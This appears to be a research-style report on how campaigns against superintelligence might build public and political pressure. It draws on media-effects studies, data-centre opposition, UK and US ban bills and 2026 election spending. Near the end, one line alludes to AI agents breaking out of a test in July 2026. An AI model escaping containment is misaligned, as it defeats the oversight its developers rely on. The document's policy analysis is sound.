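On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million people saw it, more than four in ten Americans. No AI campaign has reached an audience close to that size.

For *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people just before and after the broadcast of the nuclear war film *The Day After*. Nuclear war was more on their minds afterwards, but their views on policy changed much less. In *The Day After: The Impact of a Media Event* (1985), Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak likewise report that the film drew enormous attention but had modest effects on attitudes.

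One likely reason is that most viewers already thought nuclear war would be terrible. The film showed them a catastrophe but not how to prevent it, so a supporter of more missiles could conclude that America needed a stronger deterrent. MIRI's *Do not accept* at least asks viewers to oppose something specific.

Studies of people who watched *The Day After* support only the claim that it raised attention, though Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success in mobilising the public. The nuclear freeze movement won its state votes a year before the film aired, so the film can't have caused them.

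Experiments on American soldiers in the Second World War found a similar pattern without the problem of self-selection. Army researchers compared men who saw the "Why We Fight" films with men who didn't. According to the Social Science Research Council, the films taught the men many facts, changed their opinions less and had little or no effect on their motivation. A campaign film could therefore teach viewers about superintelligence and still lead few of them to write letters.

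The most important viewer of *The Day After* may have been Reagan, who saw it at Camp David before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In the same entry he wrote that America had to maintain a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, so the film didn't persuade him to support a nuclear freeze. Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes* describes how media researchers came to study effects on politicians and parties as well as on mass audiences. A survey of viewers would not detect a film's effect on one president, though a campaign can't count on having such an effect.

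### Al Gore's film and the cinemas that showed it

*An Inconvenient Truth*, former vice-president Al Gore's documentary about global warming, opened in May 2006 and is one of the most successful documentaries ever made. It took about $24 million in American cinemas. At the average ticket price of the time, that is fewer than 4 million tickets, equal to little more than 1% of the population.

In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen compared purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments to reduce emissions elsewhere, in places near and far from cinemas that showed the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in postcodes within ten miles of a showing, relative to those further away. The two groups followed similar patterns at other times, which makes it more likely that the film caused the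 difference.

A 50% rise can still mean few extra buyers. If 20 people in a million normally bought an offset over two months, the film would have added 10. Jacobsen also found little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film did so again a year later.

The comparison of sign-ups suggested earlier for MIRI's film would work in much the same way, but it would need to allow for cinemas choosing where to show the film. Residents near an art-house cinema in a college town were probably already more interested in climate change, which is why Jacobsen's comparison with other periods matters.

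Jessica Nolan's *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010) found that all three rose among people who had just seen the film, but a follow-up found that the greater willingness didn't reliably lead to action. Climate campaigners could at least ask viewers to buy an offset or drive less, while AI campaigners depend more on political requests. The nuclear freeze movement shows that such requests can get a response when a vote is coming.

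### Did famous Democrats make climate change partisan?

In the late 1990s, about half of both Democrats and Republicans told the pollster Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. The gap opened mostly because Democrats became more convinced. The national average rose, so a campaign that looked only at that figure would have seen progress and missed the growing divide between the parties.

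Americans were already dividing along party lines over climate change before Gore's film. In the autumn of 1997, Gore and President Bill Clinton publicly promoted action on climate change before the negotiations in Kyoto. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after this effort for *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000). Strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it, so overall opinion hardly changed.

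In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula reached a similar conclusion over a longer period: news coverage of climate change carried many more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican sceptics, and doubts among Republicans tended to grow after the Democratic messages. The timing doesn't rule out other causes, such as the fossil-fuel industry's long effort to spread doubt. It is also hard to see how a law could pass without politicians talking about it.

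A prominent messenger can therefore attract attention but alienate half the audience. The climate videos described earlier avoided this by using conservative speakers. AI campaigners can still avoid it too, because voters in both parties are worried about AI. In a conservative small town, a local pastor or business owner would be a less risky messenger than any national politician.

### Who came to "GM Nation?"

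In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a public debate, "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. It began with six regional events and spread to more than 600 meetings, many run by councils and local groups. Participants returned almost 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain.

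The organisers knew that people with strong views were more likely to come, so they recruited 77 other people who were chosen to resemble the wider public and had no record of involvement in the issue. These participants met twice in small groups and looked into the subject for themselves in the two weeks between meetings.

At first, these recruits had less definite views than people at the open meetings. As they learned more, they became more doubtful about GM crops, but also more willing to accept possible benefits such as new medicines. The organisers took this as evidence that no hidden majority favoured GM. With only 77 people, any percentage could be wrong by about 11 points either way, so the groups were more useful for learning how people reasoned than for measuring opinion.

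An independent team led by Nick Pidgeon and Tom Horlick-Jones also surveyed the public after the debate. About a third of people opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and the largest group, about four in ten, neither opposed nor supported it. The open meetings had attracted opponents far more than undecided people.

The government approved one GM maize in principle in 2004, with conditions, and the manufacturer soon withdrew it. By then farm trials had found that two other GM crops harmed wildlife more than ordinary varieties did, so the meetings weren't the only pressure on ministers. Some participants had suspected from the start that the government had already decided. A group that invites people to discuss AI and then gives them a prepared petition could face the same suspicion.

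### Putting AI on a town's agenda

An AI campaign could combine the best parts of the freeze campaign and "GM Nation?" by asking Vermont towns to vote on AI, as they did on the freeze, and by surveying residents who stay at home. A petition signed by 5% of a town's voters, or 50 people in a town of 1,000 voters, can put a question on the town meeting's agenda. The question could ask Vermont's members of Congress to support an international agreement not to build superintelligence until it can be controlled. Campaigners would need residents willing to propose the question and answer their neighbours' objections.

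Researchers could find willing residents in 60 towns, then randomly choose 30 of the towns to vote in the first year and leave the other 30 for the second. Under the same assumptions as the media-market trial, if they interviewed 50 people in each town a month after the first-year vote, they could detect a rise from 6% to about 9% in the share who name AI among their two most important issues. They should choose interviewees from the full list of residents, because otherwise the survey would cover only people who voted, and in Pittsfield there were just 45 of them.

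Few states have town meetings, so the result might not apply in Iowa or North Carolina, where campaigners would have to approach county boards or city councils. Those bodies can pass a resolution without most residents hearing about it. The freeze campaign also took about two years to get from western Massachusetts to the state ballots of 1982, and some AI campaigners believe they have no more time than that.

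## Does wider concern become political pressure, and what can go wrong?

Concern about AI turned into political pressure in 2026, but mostly over data centres, the warehouses of computers used to train and run AI. Residents held up dozens of projects, and in November voters restricted data centres almost everywhere they voted on the question. Bills to ban superintelligence also reached lawmakers in London and Washington, but had little chance of passing. People who oppose a local data centre mostly give reasons unrelated to extinction, so campaigners can't count them as supporters of a ban on superintelligence.

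### A march and 833 local groups

In February 2026 about 300 people, by the organisers' count, marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross, London. PauseAI's British branch organised the march with Pull the Plug and called it the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. The organisers said the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so perhaps 150 of the marchers came to demand a pause.

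MIRI won't call its march in Washington until 100,000 people have pledged to come, because it thinks small marches can send the wrong message. The *March to Stop Superintelligence* page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies showed 1,056 pledges in May 2026, about 1% of the target.

Campaigners who want to lead with nearer harms contrast these numbers with the opposition to data centres. Most of the figures they quote come from one research firm, Data Center Watch. It counted 833 active opposition groups across 49 states in the first quarter of 2026, up from 396 at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in those three months. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled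 or delayed* (2026).

The $130 billion combines projects that opponents stopped with projects they only delayed, so it isn't the amount the industry has lost. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, which makes the totals hard for outsiders to check, and a count of groups doesn't show how many people belong to them. It is also unfair to compare one afternoon in London with three months of activity in a country with five times Britain's population. Still, the local groups changed dozens of developers' plans, and there is no sign that the march changed any company's.

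Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of Americans opposed a data centre near them, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Gallup interviewed people from 2 to 18 March and published the results in May. Opposition was higher in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%) than in the West (63%), and hardly differed between cities and rural areas.

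### Why local projects bring people out

Residents can picture the building, the noise and the electricity bill. They can attend a council meeting on a known date, and the council can refuse permission. Each refusal also shows the next town that opposition works, which was the message that moved people to act in the protest-rights trial.

Living near a data centre matters less than this suggests. According to Fortune (2026), only 8% of Americans who say they oppose data centres live near one, so most opponents are reacting to data centres they have heard about or fear might be built. People who join local groups may well live closer.

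AI campaigners will find the legal advantage hardest to copy. Opponents of a data centre can win by persuading one council to refuse a permit, but opponents of superintelligence need a new law, and companies can keep trying to build it until one passes. In the United States, the law would have to pass the House of Representatives, get 60 votes in the Senate and be signed by the president. Even local victories against data centres may not last, since developers have begun to sue.

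### Does the concern carry over?

The best available test gives little support to some campaigners' hope that people who organise against a data centre will go on to worry about superintelligence. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between a survey that ended in March and one in June and July. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance, and demand for more regulation didn't change.

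(Annenberg's 49% is far below Gallup's 71% for the same month, probably because Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre.)

Heavy AI users were much less gloomy about AI than people who never used it, but 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users. People seem to judge data centres separately from AI itself. Four months may be too short for one opinion to influence the other, though, and the survey ended before most people could have heard about the attack on Hugging Face.

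The reasons opponents give support the same reading. In a follow-up Gallup survey in April, half of respondents mentioned data centres' use of resources such as water and energy, and few mentioned AI itself. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) asked the same question in August, after the summer's incidents, and 13% of respondents expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

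CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. But this could mean that distrust of AI leads people to oppose data centres, which wouldn't help a campaign hoping that opposition to data centres will lead people to distrust AI. None of these surveys asked about superintelligence. ControlAI could test whether a data centre dispute makes residents more receptive by advertising its letter-writing tool in towns that have just fought a data centre and in similar towns that haven't, then comparing letters per resident.

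### The direct route in Britain

ControlAI briefed lawmakers directly, one at a time, and the extinction argument gradually entered parliamentary business. In January, a peer urged the government to recognise the threat and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer traced a lifelong interest in the subject to a book, so campaigners can't take credit for every ally.

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included 15 former ministers and members of at least four parties, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

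The government refused, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it is exploring narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that bills from individual members rarely become law and often serve to publicise an issue and put pressure on ministers. By that standard the bill has had some success, but the government's position has moved only a little. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that a minister had already said in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

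In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, credits the news, pointing out that the letter came three days after Jacob Coxon's warning. That would mean Coxon spoke out on the day Sobel introduced the bill, which must have been in preparation well before. Coxon's warning may have helped to gather signatures for the letter, but it can't explain the bill.

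Voters probably contributed little. Several of the best-known signatories, such as the former civil service head Robin Butler, sit in the House of Lords and have no constituents. Emails from ControlAI's subscribers seem to have won over only a handful of members. Many of the 70 may also have supported ControlAI already, in which case the letter shows how fast existing supporters can act together but doesn't measure how many new ones the public persuaded.

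### When do legislators listen to the public?

Research on American politics suggests that broad public agreement alone has little effect on policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared public opinion on nearly 1,800 policy questions with what the government then did. After accounting for the wishes of rich people and organised interests, it found that the views of average citizens made almost no difference. However, rich and average Americans agree on most questions, so it is hard to separate the influence of the two groups.

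*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) found that state policies matched majority opinion only about half the time, but followed it more closely on issues the public cared about. Public attention therefore seems to make policy more responsive, which supports campaigners who want to make AI a higher priority for people rather than make them more worried about it.

Legislators also respond when they hear from their own districts. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose which legislators would get phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, and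 the calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it.

Michigan is one of the five states where the Future of Life Institute advertised. Calls about a specific AI bill might achieve more there than another advertisement supporting regulation. But no industry spent tens of millions of dollars opposing the anti-bullying bill.

### What the November elections showed

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres and sided against the industry in all but one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other trackers give slightly different totals. The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes, and more than half were in Ohio. Towns where people are already angry are more likely to hold such a vote, so the results don't show how an average town would vote.

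National results are harder to interpret. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor. These add up to the 56% in the Israeli account of the midterms mentioned earlier. But a voter can call several issues major, and the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher.

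In a victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that tech titans were building bunkers "while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction", according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). He was criticizing the titans as much as raising concern about the risk.

Results in the five states the Future of Life Institute targeted do not clearly show that its campaign worked. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban on new data centres, but the institute's advertisements were about children and work. Lawmakers also proposed a moratorium in 14 states, at least nine of which the institute had not targeted.

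Laurie Buckhout, a Republican House candidate in North Carolina, lost her race after the AI industry's supporters backed her with over $500,000, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Democrats won across the country that night, which is enough to explain her loss. No published evidence links the advertisements to a vote in any of the five legislatures.

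### Money on the other side

Two political funding networks fought over AI in the elections. Leading the Future wants light national rules instead of separate state laws, and Public First wants stricter oversight. NDTV Profit compiled the figures while some races were still uncalled.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and AI safety donors |
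| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks mostly avoided close contests in November. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

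Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Opponents' spending against him matched the Future of Life Institute's maximum budget for "Protect What's Human". Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* describes an early advertisement that accused him of costing New York jobs and empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats". It also inaccurately claimed that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him. Gold's (2025) *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* reports that another of the network's advertisements, for a Texas Republican, didn't mention AI at all. Explaining superintelligence would not answer either advertisement.

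Leading the Future also has a non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, which runs policy ads and doesn't have to name its donors. It planned to spend at least $10 million within months of its launch, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

Opposing advertisements tend to cancel out. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) showed people arguments from one or both sides of a local dispute. Equally strong arguments from both sides left people's opinions close to what they would have been with neither, but a strong argument could beat a weak one that people heard more often. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022), found that votes moved when one side ran more advertisements than the other, especially in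 less prominent races.

A campaign that faces a well-funded opponent should therefore expect less than the one-point effect in the North Carolina example, which assumed no opposing campaign. Outspending an opponent doesn't guarantee a win either, since Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents and he still lost. His defeat then lost the winners some support, as OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. That withdrawal is better evidence than any billboard has provided that people inside the companies can affect politics.

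### Do warnings advertise AI?

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product. The most valuable companies in history need to be selling something enormously powerful, and a technology that could wipe out civilisation should also be able to handle routine work such as answering emails. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real.

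In July 2026, Anthropic ran a television advertisement that showed a burning house, then a cemetery after a voice asked "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, reports that the closing message was that there is "hope in hard questions", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had thought the advertisement was satire. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political committee. A sceptical voter could easily conclude that the company is promoting fear of AI while offering itself as the remedy.

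Serazio's own research weakens the charge that extinction warnings help sell AI, since the themes he found in more than 70 AI commercials included empowerment and efficiency. If such warnings helped sales, companies would presumably use them more often. The charge also fits companies better than campaigners such as MIRI, which sells no AI. Researchers could test it by showing people an extinction warning and then asking whether they would buy or invest in AI. Until someone does, campaigners can protect themselves by refusing industry money and saying so.

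### Fatalism and false alarms

People who believe that catastrophe is coming may decide there is no point in acting. The research on fear appeals described earlier found no reliable backlash, but fear may harm effort more than attitudes. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 approaches in 63 countries for *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). The gloomiest message was the most effective at getting people to share information about climate change, but it also reduced the effort they put into a dull task that paid for tree planting. Alarming videos about AI could likewise spread widely while few viewers write a letter.

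A warning can also go out of date. Serazio opens by describing alarm about a dangerous new model and demands for a halt, then reveals that this was in March 2023. Coxon said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

Suppose the true chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade is 10%. Then there is a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade and the public remembers the warning as a failed prediction, even though the estimate was right. The warning would also look like a false alarm if a ban worked.

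*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a history of false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped taking shelter. AI campaigners can reduce the risk that people will ignore their warnings in the same way by giving probabilities instead of dates and by making near-term predictions that people can check. A campaigner who had said in 2025 that AI agents would soon break out of a test would have gained credibility in July 2026.

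### Division by party

In late 2025 almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. The midterms put that balance at risk, because Democrats made Big Tech a target while President Trump defended data centres and attacked communities that blocked them. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the leader of the House progressive caucus calls the results an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake.

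Democrats are already more likely than Republicans to say the government has done too little to regulate AI, by 80% to 58% in Annenberg's summer survey. If House Democrats now lead on the issue, Republican voters could turn against regulation, as happened with climate change.

Most Republicans still oppose local data centres, and several Republican politicians turned against them before the election. Texas governor Greg Abbott stopped issuing new permits but still lost. In July, members of both parties sponsored a bill requiring AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that Steve Bannon and the American Federation of Teachers both support the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Campaigners working in Republican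 towns would benefit from finding a Republican sponsor before buying advertising.

### Support for badly made rules

Public pressure can produce a flawed law. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as AI able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything, and a court might decide that existing systems already meet it. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

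The British bill defines superintelligence by its effects. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it covers AI that can seriously damage national security by displacing human authorities or making them ineffective. This definition is closer to what campaigners fear, but a developer may not know whether a system has that ability until it is too late. The bill tries to deal with this by letting the government restrict "precursors", which gives officials wide discretion.

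Supporters can reply that committees exist to fix such problems and that a demand has to come before a finished law. That is a fair answer for voters, who can say what they want without settling a definition, but a weaker one for ControlAI, which wrote the British bill and advised on the American one.

Miotti acknowledges that even a well-drafted national law wouldn't stop a company from building superintelligence abroad, so both bills also call for international agreements. Data centre bans have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A developer that loses a vote in an Ohio town can look for land in another state, and the town will have protected its water supply without making dangerous AI any less likely.
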